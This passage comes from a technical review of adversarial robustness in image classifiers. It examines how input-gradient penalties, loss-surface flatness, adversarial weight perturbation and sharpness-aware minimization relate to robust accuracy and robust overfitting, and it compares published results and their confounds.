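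Earlier attempts had given poor or inconclusive results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, had much more success on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a modern type of image classifier. They minimised a weighted sum of the clean loss and the norm of its input gradient, using clean images only. The robust accuracies are under AutoAttack:

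| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, three-step | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch. It trails adversarial training by 0.4 points at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and by 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected of a first-order approximation, which gets worse further from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training might have had a larger lead at the smaller limits if they had trained it for them. A somewhat stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

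The method depends heavily on the activation function. In a ResNet-50 with the ReLU, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of only 6.82%, compared with 31.60% for adversarial training. With the smooth GeLU, the figures were 30.00% and 32.64%. Reducing a gradient requires information about how it changes with the weights. The slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1, so some of this information is missing. This may also explain some of the earlier failures.

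This is good evidence that lowering input gradients can cause robustness, since ordinary training does not make the same network robust. But the gradient norm does not determine how robust a network is. On validation images, the adversarially trained transformer had a slightly larger average input gradient than the transformer trained with the stronger penalty, yet it was 3.6 points more robust. The penalised network might have more curvature between the clean and the attacked image, which the gradient at the clean image does not measure.

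The direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a transformer to align its gradients with the edges in the image, without penalising gradient size, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255. This does not prove that direction alone is enough, because the training may also have made the gradients smaller.

The gradient norm clearly separates robust public models from vulnerable ones. An ordinary Swin transformer had an average norm of 3,892 on validation images, and an adversarially trained one of the same size had 37. Among the three adversarially trained models compared, those with smaller norms also had higher robust accuracy, but three models with different architectures are too few to establish a ranking.

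### Lower error with a larger gap

The penalty's success is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that larger input gradients on training images go with smaller robust gaps, because robust error and the robust gap are different outcomes. Like other networks without adversarial training, the ordinary transformer has a robust error of 100% and almost certainly a gap of zero. The penalised transformer has a robust error of about 48%, and its gap is very unlikely to be negative. Reducing the input gradients therefore lowered the error and probably widened the gap.

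Among networks that all have some robustness, overfitting could also produce the same association by shrinking the gradients around training images as the gap widens. Small gradients on held-out images would still be desirable.

A method can also narrow the gap without making the network more robust. In *What You See is What You Get* (2022), adding noise to the weight gradients during adversarial training cut the robust gap from about 30 percentage points to less than 10. A little noise also raised robust test accuracy, but accuracy fell as more was added, even though the gap stayed small.

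In Yoshida and Miyato's large-batch experiments on STL-10, the adversarially trained DenseNet had a gap of 1.5 points between clean training and test accuracy, compared with 9.6 for plain training, but its test accuracy of 67.6% was the lowest of the four methods.

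## Confounds that change the size or sign of the correlation

The rank correlation between average-case flatness and the robust generalisation gap is 0.68 across the methods that Stutz and colleagues compared and −0.36 across the networks that Kim and colleagues pooled. Both teams trained on CIFAR-10 and used the same formula for flatness, but they measured flatness on different images, used different attacks and pooled different kinds of networks. Such choices can change the correlation even if the underlying relation between flatness and robustness stays the same.

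### Loss, error and gap as targets

Two networks from the full results of Stutz and colleagues show how much the correlation depends on the target. One uses MiSH, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, and the other keeps the ReLU but trains at a constant learning rate of 0.05.

| | MiSH | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | 1.58 | 0.44 |
| Robust test loss | 3.65 | 1.92 |
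| Robust generalisation gap | 54.5 points | 25.1 points |
| Robust test error | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Robust test error with early stopping | 53.7% | 58.9% |

The flatter network has a much lower robust loss and a much smaller gap, but a higher robust error. The 3.1-point difference in robust error at the end of training could be sampling error on 1,000 images, but the 5.2-point difference with early stopping is harder to explain that way.

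The gap is the most misleading of these targets, because a network that fits nothing has a gap of zero. Less extreme cases are common. For example, Stutz and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as it caused a mistake. Compared with the baseline, this reduced the gap from 52.1 to 35.7 points and the robust loss from 3.91 to 3.43, but raised the robust error from 62.8% to 65.7%.

Papers also use "robust generalisation gap" to mean different quantities. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* defines it as a difference in robust loss, whereas Kim and colleagues define it as a difference in robust error. A theorem about one gap doesn't directly predict a correlation with the other.

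The two large comparisons disagree on the sign of the correlation between flatness and the generalisation gap, but they agree on the sign for robust error. In both, flatter networks tend to have lower robust error, with a tau of 0.49 among the 19 methods of Stutz and colleagues and 0.42 in the larger pool.

### Training images and test images

Stutz and colleagues mostly measured flatness on the same 1,000 test images they used to measure robust loss, so robust loss is both the outcome and one of the two terms in the flatness measure. Subtracting it does not make flatness independent of robust loss, because confident mistakes on the test images can raise both. Such a correlation may describe robust overfitting well, but it is not a prediction. Anyone who has labelled test images and can attack them can count the errors directly, which takes less computation than attacking the images again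 for each of ten random changes to the weights.

Kim and colleagues used only training images. When Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on the first 1,000 training images instead of test images, flatter networks still had lower robust loss on test images, but the points scattered more widely. They give no coefficient, so we can't say how much of the correlation of 0.85 comes from measuring flatness and robust loss on the same test images. The direction of the trend didn't change, so the choice of images alone is unlikely to explain why the two studies found opposite signs.

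The correlation can also depend on whether sharpness is measured on clean or attacked images. In Stutz and colleagues' baseline run, worst-case sharpness of the clean loss rose along with robust overfitting, even though the measure used no attacked images. Across their networks, the same measure had no clear relation to robust loss. A measure can therefore track overfitting within one run without helping to choose between finished networks.

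### What confidence does to loss and gradients

A classifier can become more confident without changing any decision, and this alone changes most of the quantities in this literature. Take two classes and a linear score $wx$, with $w=1$ and $x=1$. The margin $m$ is the score if the network is right and minus the score if it is wrong. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the input gradient has size

$$\frac{|w|}{1+e^{m}}.$$

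Now compare an image that the model gets right, with a margin of 1, with one that it gets wrong, with a margin of −1, and then multiply the score by 5:

| Image | Score | Margin | Loss | Input gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Original | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Right | Times 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | Original | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | Times 5 | −5 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.99 |

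The change leaves the errors the same, but it shrinks the input gradient by a factor of eight on the correctly classified image and increases it almost sevenfold on the misclassified one. The model classifies most training images correctly but a smaller share of held-out images, so the same change can shrink training gradients while increasing held-out gradients.

Higher confidence can raise or lower a model's gradient norm, depending on the images used to measure it. The baseline of Stutz and colleagues misclassified 0.33% of clean training images and 20.2% of clean test images. If all its margins were 1 or −1, multiplying the scores by 5 would lower the mean input gradient on training images from 0.27 to 0.05 and raise it on test images from 0.36 to 1.03. In this example, the gradient shrinks only if the model misclassifies fewer than about 5% of the images. It would therefore grow on attacked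 training images, where the baseline's error was 10.7%.

The generalisation gap in loss changes too. The losses of the wrong and the right image differ by exactly $|m|$, so

$$\text{gap in loss}=|m|\times\text{gap in error}.$$

Multiplying the scores by 5 therefore makes the gap in loss five times as large but does not change the gap in error. The upper bound in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* also increases with this scaling, because it grows with the product of the layers' weight norms. In that paper's experiments, networks with larger weight norms also had larger robust gaps. A correlation between flatness and a gap in loss may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights.

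Average-case flatness also depends on confidence, as the example of the doubled last layer showed, and the effect can be the same for right and wrong answers. If a random weight change is equally likely to raise or lower the margin by 3, the mean loss rises by 0.76 on both images. With scores five times as large, it rises by 4.99 on both. This is only a tendency, because real weight changes need not move margins up and down equally.

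Training tends to increase confidence. Feng and Paudice proved this for adversarial training of a linear classifier with the logistic loss, on data that some linear classifier can separate even under attack. At any constant learning rate, gradient descent lengthens the weight vector without limit while its direction converges. If the learning rate and robust margin are both 1, the length after $t$ steps is at least $\ln(1+t/2)$, which is 3.9 after 100 steps and 8.5 after 10,000. The theorem does not carry over directly to deep networks, because they are usually trained with weight decay, which counteracts this growth. It still suggests that studies should compare networks trained for the same length of time.

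A robust loss above 2.3, the loss of a uniform guess, is a sign that a network assigns high confidence to wrong answers. Of the 74 networks for which Stutz and colleagues list a robust test loss, 40 end training above this value, but only two do with early stopping. So in more than half of the networks, much of the variation in robust loss at the end of training reflects the level of confidence in wrong answers. This is probably one reason flatness is more strongly related to robust loss than to robust error.

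Confidence on the training images may also help explain why Kim and colleagues found smaller robust gaps in networks with larger input gradients on those images. Among networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5, the size of the input gradient has a correlation of −0.63 with the gap, and clean training loss has almost the same correlation, −0.62. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because among networks with similar attacked training losses, the correlation for clean loss is close to zero (0.03), while the one for the input gradient is still −0.35.

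### Networks without adversarial training in the pool

Kim and colleagues' pool of 1,344 networks included 192 with no adversarial training. Their description of the training confirms this count, since they varied the number of attack steps only for the three adversarial methods.

One network in seven sounds harmless, but rank correlations count pairs. Pairs of one ordinary and one adversarially trained network make up

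$$\frac{192\times1152}{1344\times1343/2}\approx 24.5\%$$

of the total. The ordinary networks have gaps close to zero. If all 192 have higher values of some measure than the other networks, that measure gets a tau of about −0.25 with the gap, even if it has no relation to the gap within either group. If they all have lower values, tau is about 0.25.

This could account for most of the correlation of −0.36 for average-case flatness. If every ordinary network were sharper than every adversarially trained one, a tau of only −0.16 among the adversarially trained networks would produce that total. When Kim and colleagues left out networks with an attacked training loss above 1.5, which removes those without robustness, tau was −0.15. The same explanation fits less well for PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images. A total of 0.59 would require a tau of 0.47 among the adversarially trained networks,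 but tau in the restricted pool was 0.26.

The restriction removes other networks as well, which may explain the difference. Half of the 1,152 adversarially trained networks used a single attack step, and some of these may have collapsed through catastrophic overfitting, which also leaves a gap close to zero. The restriction changes most of the correlations with the gap, in both directions:

| Measure, on training images | All networks | Attacked training loss at most 1.5 |
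|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness, attacked | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Estimated sharpness, clean | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Estimated sharpness, attacked | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Weight-gradient norm, clean | 0.07 | −0.34 |
| Weight-gradient norm, attacked | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| Input-gradient norm, clean | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 |

Including non-robust networks can hide a correlation as well as create one. Excluding them moves the correlation for the weight-gradient norm on clean images from near zero to moderately negative, and has the opposite effect for the same norm on attacked images. Boundary thickness looks informative only when these networks are excluded.

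Even when networks are compared only within each training method, the published averages can mislead because ordinary training gets a quarter of the weight. For attacked training loss, the average tau over the four methods is −0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Three adversarial methods near −0.80 and ordinary training near 0.1 would give these figures. If those were the actual values, the average understates the correlation's strength within each adversarial method.

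The choice of dataset can also change the correlation. In ordinary training, Dziugaite and colleagues found measures that worked in about 90% of the training environments on house-number images alone, but not when they included CIFAR-10. Neither of the two large comparisons of adversarially trained networks tests whether the dataset matters for flatness, because all the networks trained for them used CIFAR-10, though the public models that Kim and colleagues added cover two more datasets.

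### How far and in which units the weights move

Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness by changing the weights within radii of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each layer's norm. The relation to robust loss was visible at every radius. At 25%, however, the measured values were all between 0 and 0.4, and the rise in sharpness during robust overfitting was hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

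Worst-case flatness is more sensitive to the choice of radius. At 0.00075, it was strongly related to robust loss, apart from a few outliers that included AWP. At 0.005, the values varied so much that the relation became unclear, and the measured loss soon reached unreasonable levels during training. Researchers who tested only one radius could therefore have concluded that worst-case flatness matters a lot or hardly at all, depending on which one they chose.

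Measured flatness depends on how random weight changes are scaled, as well as on their chosen size. Many researchers scale the changes to the norm of each convolutional filter, while Stutz and colleagues scale them to the norm of each layer. For Stutz and colleagues' baseline, the changes have an average length of 21.5 with filter scaling and 33.1 with layer scaling. The loss surface looks flatter with filter scaling, mainly because the changes are 35% shorter.

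Batch normalisation rescales a layer's output to a standard size, which cancels the scale of the preceding weights, so the rescaling problem arises here too when the noise has a fixed size. Kim and colleagues merged batch normalisation layers into the preceding weights before computing PAC-Bayes flatness, but not for estimated sharpness or average-case flatness. They say that no precise solution exists for all architectures. Stutz and colleagues left the parameters of these layers unchanged. The flatness measures therefore differ in which parameters they disturb, as well as in how they summarise the result.

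### Attacks that follow the weights and attacks that stay fixed

The worst perturbation of an image depends on the network. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* identifies this as a main obstacle to proving bounds for robust loss, because two networks with nearly the same weights generally have different adversarial examples. Anyone measuring flatness faces the same problem and has to decide whether to recompute the adversarial examples after changing the weights.

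The decision can matter a great deal. Let a model with one weight $a$ have the loss $\tfrac12(a+\delta)^2$, where the attacker may choose any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. At $a=0$ the worst choices are 1 and −1, and the robust loss is 0.5. Suppose the attack has settled on $\delta=1$, and change the weight by 0.1 in either direction:

| | Loss at $a=0.1$ | Loss at $a=-0.1$ | Mean rise |
|---|---|---|---|
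| Attack fixed at $\delta=1$ | 0.605 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| New attack after each change | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.105 |

With a fixed attack, the loss falls on one side because the old perturbation now works against the attacker. Recomputing the attack switches it to $\delta=-1$ on that side, and the average rise is 21 times larger than with the fixed attack. The Hessian at the fixed attack is 1, which predicts the fixed-attack average rise of 0.005 but cannot capture the kink in the robust loss at $a=0$.

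Feng and Paudice hold the attack fixed to save computation, since the full Hessian would require differentiating through the whole attack. They call this standard practice and cite six studies from 2018 to 2026 that do it. Their finding that sharpness falls during adversarial training therefore applies to sharpness measured with the attack fixed. At least in their two-weight model, the conclusion also holds when the attack is not fixed. The jump in slope at the kink is proportional to the square of a weight that training drives to zero, so the kink disappears along with the curvature.

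Stutz and colleagues rerun the attack after every weight change. They compute the starting robust loss from the worst of ten restarts, but describe only a plain 20-step attack for the randomly changed weights. A weaker attack there would make every network look slightly flatter than it is. Kim and colleagues also rerun the attack for average-case flatness, but for estimated sharpness and PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images, they change the weights and keep the images from the original attack. Two rows of their results table can therefore differ in whether the attack was rerun, as well as in the kind of flatness measured.

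### Weak attacks and masked gradients

If an attack fails, the network looks more robust than it is, and it may look flat for the same reason. In single-precision arithmetic, a margin of 18 makes the probability of the correct class round to exactly 1. A program that computes the gradient from this rounded value gets zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in one published CIFAR-10 model. Such a network has small gradients and a nearly flat clean loss on the images it classifies correctly, and it seems hard to attack. A pool with several such networks would support the flat-minimum hypothesis for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

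Most attacks in these studies fail only partly, but how much error they miss varies with flatness. In the main comparison of 19 methods by Stutz and colleagues, PGD found less robust error than AutoAttack, by an average of 2.6 percentage points for the ten flattest networks and 1.1 points for the other nine. The flatter group's average robust error was 5.3 points lower under AutoAttack and 6.8 points lower under PGD. PGD, the weaker attack, therefore exaggerates the advantage of flatness here, but most of that advantage remains under AutoAttack.

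Among the eight public networks that Stutz and colleagues measured, a single network weakens the correlation between sharpness and robust error when PGD is used instead of AutoAttack. Tau is −0.47 with AutoAttack and −0.11 with PGD. This network is the flattest of the eight, and it has the lowest robust error under PGD (36.6%) but only the fourth lowest under AutoAttack (45.8%). Its error differs by 9.2 points between the two attacks, compared with 2.3 to 5.7 points for the other seven.

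PGD and AutoAttack match closely on 30 public networks, so a large distortion of the gap in Kim and colleagues' results is unlikely. Robust error could still be shifted by a few points in favour of flat networks.

### Repeated measurements and repeated training

The rescaling test by Stutz and colleagues also happens to show how noisy average-case flatness is, because it repeats the measurement on three versions of the baseline. Average-case flatness was 1.36 with halved weights, 1.21 with the original weights and 1.27 with doubled weights. These differences come from the random weight changes used to measure it. The difference between weight averaging, at 1.28, and the baseline is therefore too small to interpret, as are most of the differences between batch sizes of 64 and 256. The differences between the flattest and sharpest methods are much larger than this noise.

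Flatness also varies between training runs. In the same test, worst-case flatness was almost identical for the three versions, at 6.48 to 6.50, so the drop to 5.1 after retraining came from the training run, not the measurement. Kim and colleagues trained as many networks as there are combinations of settings, so each combination has a single run. Chance differences between runs average out in a pool of this size, but they add noise to comparisons where only one setting changes.

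*Position* (2025), on the fragility of generalisation measures in deep learning, proposes that researchers test whether a measure is stable under modest changes in network size, training settings, optimiser or stopping point. It argues that generalisation itself is largely stable under such changes, so a measure that captures the cause should be stable too. This argument must be adjusted for adversarial training, where robust overfitting makes robust error depend strongly on the stopping point, so a good measure should also change with the stopping point.

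The two large comparisons mostly control for different confounds. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness during training and did not try to predict robustness, so several rows do not apply to their study.

| Possible confound | Stutz and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Mainly robust loss; error and gap also reported | Mainly the gap in error; robust accuracy also reported | Does not apply |
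| Images for the measure | Mainly test images; one check on training images | Training images | Training images |
| Fit to the training images | Reported, not held constant | Held nearly constant in one analysis | Not held constant |
| Confidence | Not controlled; change of trend at a loss of 2.3 noted | Partly, by grouping on attacked training loss | Squared error instead of cross-entropy |
| Networks without adversarial training | None in the pool | 192; removed by a loss limit in one analysis | Separate curves |
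| Stopping point | Last and best epochs compared | Both in the pool; held fixed in one analysis | Whole runs shown |
| Scale of the weights | Changes relative to each layer | Relative for some measures, absolute for others | Raw eigenvalue |
| Attack after a weight change | New attack | New attack for average-case flatness only | Fixed |
| Attack strength | AutoAttack for error, 20-step PGD for loss | Ten-step PGD; AutoAttack check on 30 public networks | Does not apply |
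| Repeated training | Baseline retrained for worst-case flatness | One run per combination | Same pattern in several architectures |

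## Experiments that make minima flatter on purpose

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) flattens the robust loss surface during training and makes networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, it beats plain adversarial training by about ten percentage points at the end of training, but by only about three when both methods keep the weights from their best epoch. Because researchers imposed the change, the gain cannot result from the choice of networks, as a correlation across a pool of networks can. But AWP also makes a network fit its training images less closely, and several results suggest that this accounts for much of the gain.

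### What an intervention has to hold fixed

Suppose a team trains two sets of networks on the same data for the same number of steps, and adds a flatness term to the objective for one set. If the networks trained with the term are reliably more robust, the term caused the improvement. But the term may also have changed the training error, the size of the weights or the network's confidence, and any of these changes, rather than flatness, could explain the improvement.

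To isolate flatness, the team would have to keep all of these the same, along with the stopping rule. Rescaling a trained network's weights comes close, since it changes some measures of flatness and nothing else, so robust error stays the same. Training methods always change several things together, but the team can vary the strength of the flatness term and check whether robustness keeps rising as the loss surface gets flatter. It can also flatten the surface by different methods and check whether equally flat networks are equally robust.

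### How AWP works and what it gains

Wu, Xia and Wang presented the method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Each training step has four parts:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten steps of PGD.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient $g_l$ of their mean loss for each layer $l$. Move the layer's weights along it by a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of their norm.
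3. Compute the gradient of the loss again at the changed weights.
4. Restore the old weights and update them with the gradient from the changed weights.

In symbols, with learning rate $\eta$ and $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for the robust loss,

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+v).$$

With $\gamma=0.005$, a layer of norm 20 moves by 0.1. For such small changes,

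$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+v)\approx L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)+\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\,\|g_l\| ,$$

so AWP is roughly a penalty on the weight-gradient norm for attacked training images, multiplied by the size of the weights. An experiment with AWP therefore changes flatness and gradient norms together and cannot tell their effects apart.

The baseline of Wu, Xia and Wang was a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. It ended with 84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. In ordinary training the gap in clean accuracy is below 10 points. The next table gives robust test accuracy under 20-step PGD at a limit of 8/255:

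| Dataset | Plain, best epoch | AWP, best epoch | Plain, end | AWP, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 59.12% | 44.49% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 55.39% | 44.44% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 30.71% | 20.82% | 30.28% |

The AWP figure for the best CIFAR-10 epoch is for $\gamma=0.005$, and the other AWP figures are for $\gamma=0.01$. AWP's advantage on CIFAR-10 is 10.3 points at the end of training and 2.6 points at the best epoch. Early stopping alone raises the plain network's score by 8.4 points, so it can achieve most of AWP's end-of-training advantage without AWP.

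The remaining gain is too large to be noise. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports robust accuracy at the best epoch of 52.32% for plain adversarial training and 55.54% for AWP, with standard deviations of 0.3 or less. Wu, Xia and Wang also found gains under AutoAttack. On a wide residual network, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. A single AWP step on the weights adds about 8% to training time, and further steps hardly help.

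### Flatter surfaces without better robustness

Flatter minima improve robustness only up to a point. Wu, Xia and Wang found that robustness clearly improved for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02 they got the flattest surface and the smallest robust gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

They saw the same thing when they compared training methods. Plain adversarial training with early stopping had a flatter surface than TRADES, MART or training with extra unlabelled images, but it was not the most robust, and its robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. They concluded that a flatter surface directly narrows the gap between training and test robustness, but improves test robustness only if the network also fits its attacked training images well.

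Wu, Xia and Wang also tried random weight changes in place of loss-raising ones. The random changes had to have the same norm as the weights ($\gamma=1$) to produce a surface about as flat as AWP's at $\gamma=0.005$. Robust test accuracy hardly improved for random changes up to $\gamma=0.3$, and it fell from 0.6 upwards. The two methods therefore gave similar flatness but very different robustness. They blame the poor training accuracy under such large changes, which again makes fit part of the explanation. The result is awkward for the PAC-Bayes argument behind AWP, because the bound requires tolerance to random noise specifically. However, they judged flatness from plots along random directions, so the two surfaces match only approximately.

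AWP itself makes the network fit its training images considerably less well. Stutz and colleagues found that it narrowed the robust gap by 40.9 points, of which 32.4 came from more errors on training images and 8.5 from fewer errors on test images.

Yu and colleagues grouped attacked training images by their current loss and computed AWP's weight change from one group at a time. Using low-loss images was enough to prevent robust overfitting, while using high-loss images did not prevent it and made the network less robust. They conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that robustness to weight changes does not in itself produce robustness to attacks.

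Their own method perturbs the weights only to raise the loss on images whose loss is below 1.7, and stops once no image is below that value. A loss of 1.7 means the network gives the correct class an 18% probability. The method thus limits how well the network can fit its easiest images. It reached 58.55% at the best CIFAR-10 epoch and 58.01% at the end, about three points more than AWP with full worst-case weight changes.

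Part of that lead may come from the attack, though. On a wide residual network, Yu and colleagues also used an attack that works on differences between class scores instead of cross-entropy:

| Training | 20-step PGD | Attack on score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.47% | 54.51% |
| AWP | 58.57% | 55.78% |
| AWP on low-loss images only | 62.87% | 56.62% |

The modified method's lead over plain training shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.1, and AWP's lead shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.3. A network with low confidence on its training images may simply be harder for PGD to attack through the cross-entropy loss.

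### Averaged weights and softer targets

A gentler way to look for a flat region is to average a network's weights over the course of training and evaluate the network at that average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined this with a second kind of smoothing, training the network to match the softer class probabilities of another trained network. They report that the combination reduces robust overfitting on five image datasets and with three ways of generating attacks. To rule out masked gradients, they also tested with attacks computed on other networks.

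Their combined method does not show that flatness is responsible. Averaging can lower the loss without making the surface any flatter. Suppose SGD bounces around the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, and the weight has variance $s^2$. A single set of weights then has an average excess loss of $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, and the mean of $k$ independent ones has

$$\frac{\lambda s^2}{2k}.$$

The curvature is $\lambda$ at both points. This would fit Stutz and colleagues' finding that averaging lowered robust error without making the network flatter.

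Training on softer targets lowers a network's confidence, which changes most measures of flatness. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the usual labels, which assign full probability to one class even when the image has been attacked. They observe that robust networks tend to give smoother probabilities that better match their accuracy. If they are right, a flatter loss surface could be a by-product of lower confidence.

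### Penalising correlated weights

S2O, the penalty on correlated weights by Jin and colleagues, does not target flatness itself. It estimates the correlations from the features entering the last layer. Let $C$ be the matrix of average products between pairs of features. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of

$$A_{ij}=\frac{(C^{-1})_{ij}}{\sqrt{(C^{-1})_{ii}\,(C^{-1})_{jj}}},$$

computed once for clean and once for attacked images. The division removes all information about scale, so rescaling the features against the last layer's weights changes that layer's curvature but not the penalty.

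The most useful results of Jin and colleagues come from varying the strength of the penalty on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

| Penalty strength | Robust training accuracy, PGD | Robust test accuracy, PGD | Gap | Robust test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
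| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

A mild penalty of strength 0.1 raises robust accuracy under PGD by 2.3 points and worsens the fit to the training images by only 0.8 points, so most of the reduction in the gap comes from higher robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack the gain is 1.2 points. A strength of 0.3 gives the smallest gap in the table, little more than half its original size. But that network is slightly less robust under AutoAttack than one trained without the penalty, so choosing the strength by the gap would select the least robust network.

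The baseline has a gap of 9.56 points, far below the 41 points that Wu, Xia and Wang found after full training. Its training accuracy is close to theirs at the best epoch, so the networks in the table had probably not yet overfitted much.

S2O adds little to stronger methods. When added to TRADES with AWP, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.4% on a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 56.2% to 55.9% on a wide residual network. S2O also increases training time by about 20%.

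### SAM on clean images

All these methods combine a weight intervention with adversarial training. To isolate the effect of flattening, one can train only on clean images. Foret and colleagues designed SAM for such training in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Zhang, He and colleagues tested whether SAM also gives robustness in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024).

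They used weak attacks. One limited the total length of the change to 32/255, a quarter of the usual value, and another limited the change per pixel value to 1/255, an eighth of the usual value. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and $\rho$ is the radius within which SAM changes the weights:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, total length 32/255 | PGD, 1/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
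| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | 84.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Adversarial, total length 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.1% |

SAM raises robust accuracy by up to 20 points without lowering clean accuracy, but it remains 28 to 33 points behind adversarial training. The paper reports both 47.8% and 57.8% for the same setting with $\rho=0.3$, so the individual figures need some caution. The overall pattern also holds on CIFAR-100, where SAM raised robust accuracy from 11.4% to 25.4%.

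Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM when clean accuracy is the priority, because adversarial training lowers it. But much of that loss comes from training against strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, mild adversarial training, against changes of total length 16/255, had a robust accuracy of 57.9%, more than double the 25.4% of SAM with $\rho=0.4$. Its clean accuracy was about four points lower, at 74.3% compared with 78.7%.

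A linear classifier with score $w\cdot x$ suggests why SAM works. Changing the image by a length $\epsilon$ can lower the score by up to $\epsilon\|w\|$, and changing the weights by a length $\rho$ can lower it by up to $\rho\|x\|$. For one image the two changes are interchangeable, so training against weight changes also trains against an image attack of a corresponding size. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for a linear layer inside a network.

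The equivalence weakens in a batch, because SAM has to use the same weight change for every image. If 128 images have equal norm and are at right angles to each other, the worst shared change lowers each score by $\rho\|x\|/\sqrt{128}$, about an eleventh of the drop possible for a single image. The exact factor depends on how much the images overlap, but an attack that perturbs each image separately will be stronger.

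Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by the features that the network learns. In their model, one feature is too large for an attacker to reverse, and many others are only weakly related to the label and easy to reverse. Let $\eta$ be the average strength of the weak features. Adversarial training with limit $\epsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon},$$

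whereas SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$ for small $\rho$. With $\epsilon=\eta/2$, adversarial training doubles the weight. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM raises it by 0.7%. By this account SAM improves robustness because it changes which features the network relies on, and the flatter minimum need not play any part.

### Whether flatness is the cause

Studies of ordinary training have examined the causal question more directly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, identify three situations for two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the architecture:

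- Flatness provably implies generalisation.
- Some of the flattest networks do not generalise, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too.
- Some of the flattest networks do not generalise, but algorithms that minimise sharpness still find ones that do.

The last case matters most here. If some of the flattest networks generalise and others do not, flatness cannot explain the difference, and something else must lead the algorithm to the ones that generalise.

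A short calculation shows how a very flat network can fail on new images. Take a network with a single output $f(x;w)$ and the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, and suppose it fits all $n$ training images perfectly. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is then

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_wf(x_i;w)\|^2 .$$

The flatness measure uses only training images. Two networks that behave alike on those images are therefore equally flat, even if one is wrong on all other images. Whether such a network exists depends on the architecture, which fits the finding of Wen and colleagues that the relation between flatness and generalisation differs between settings.

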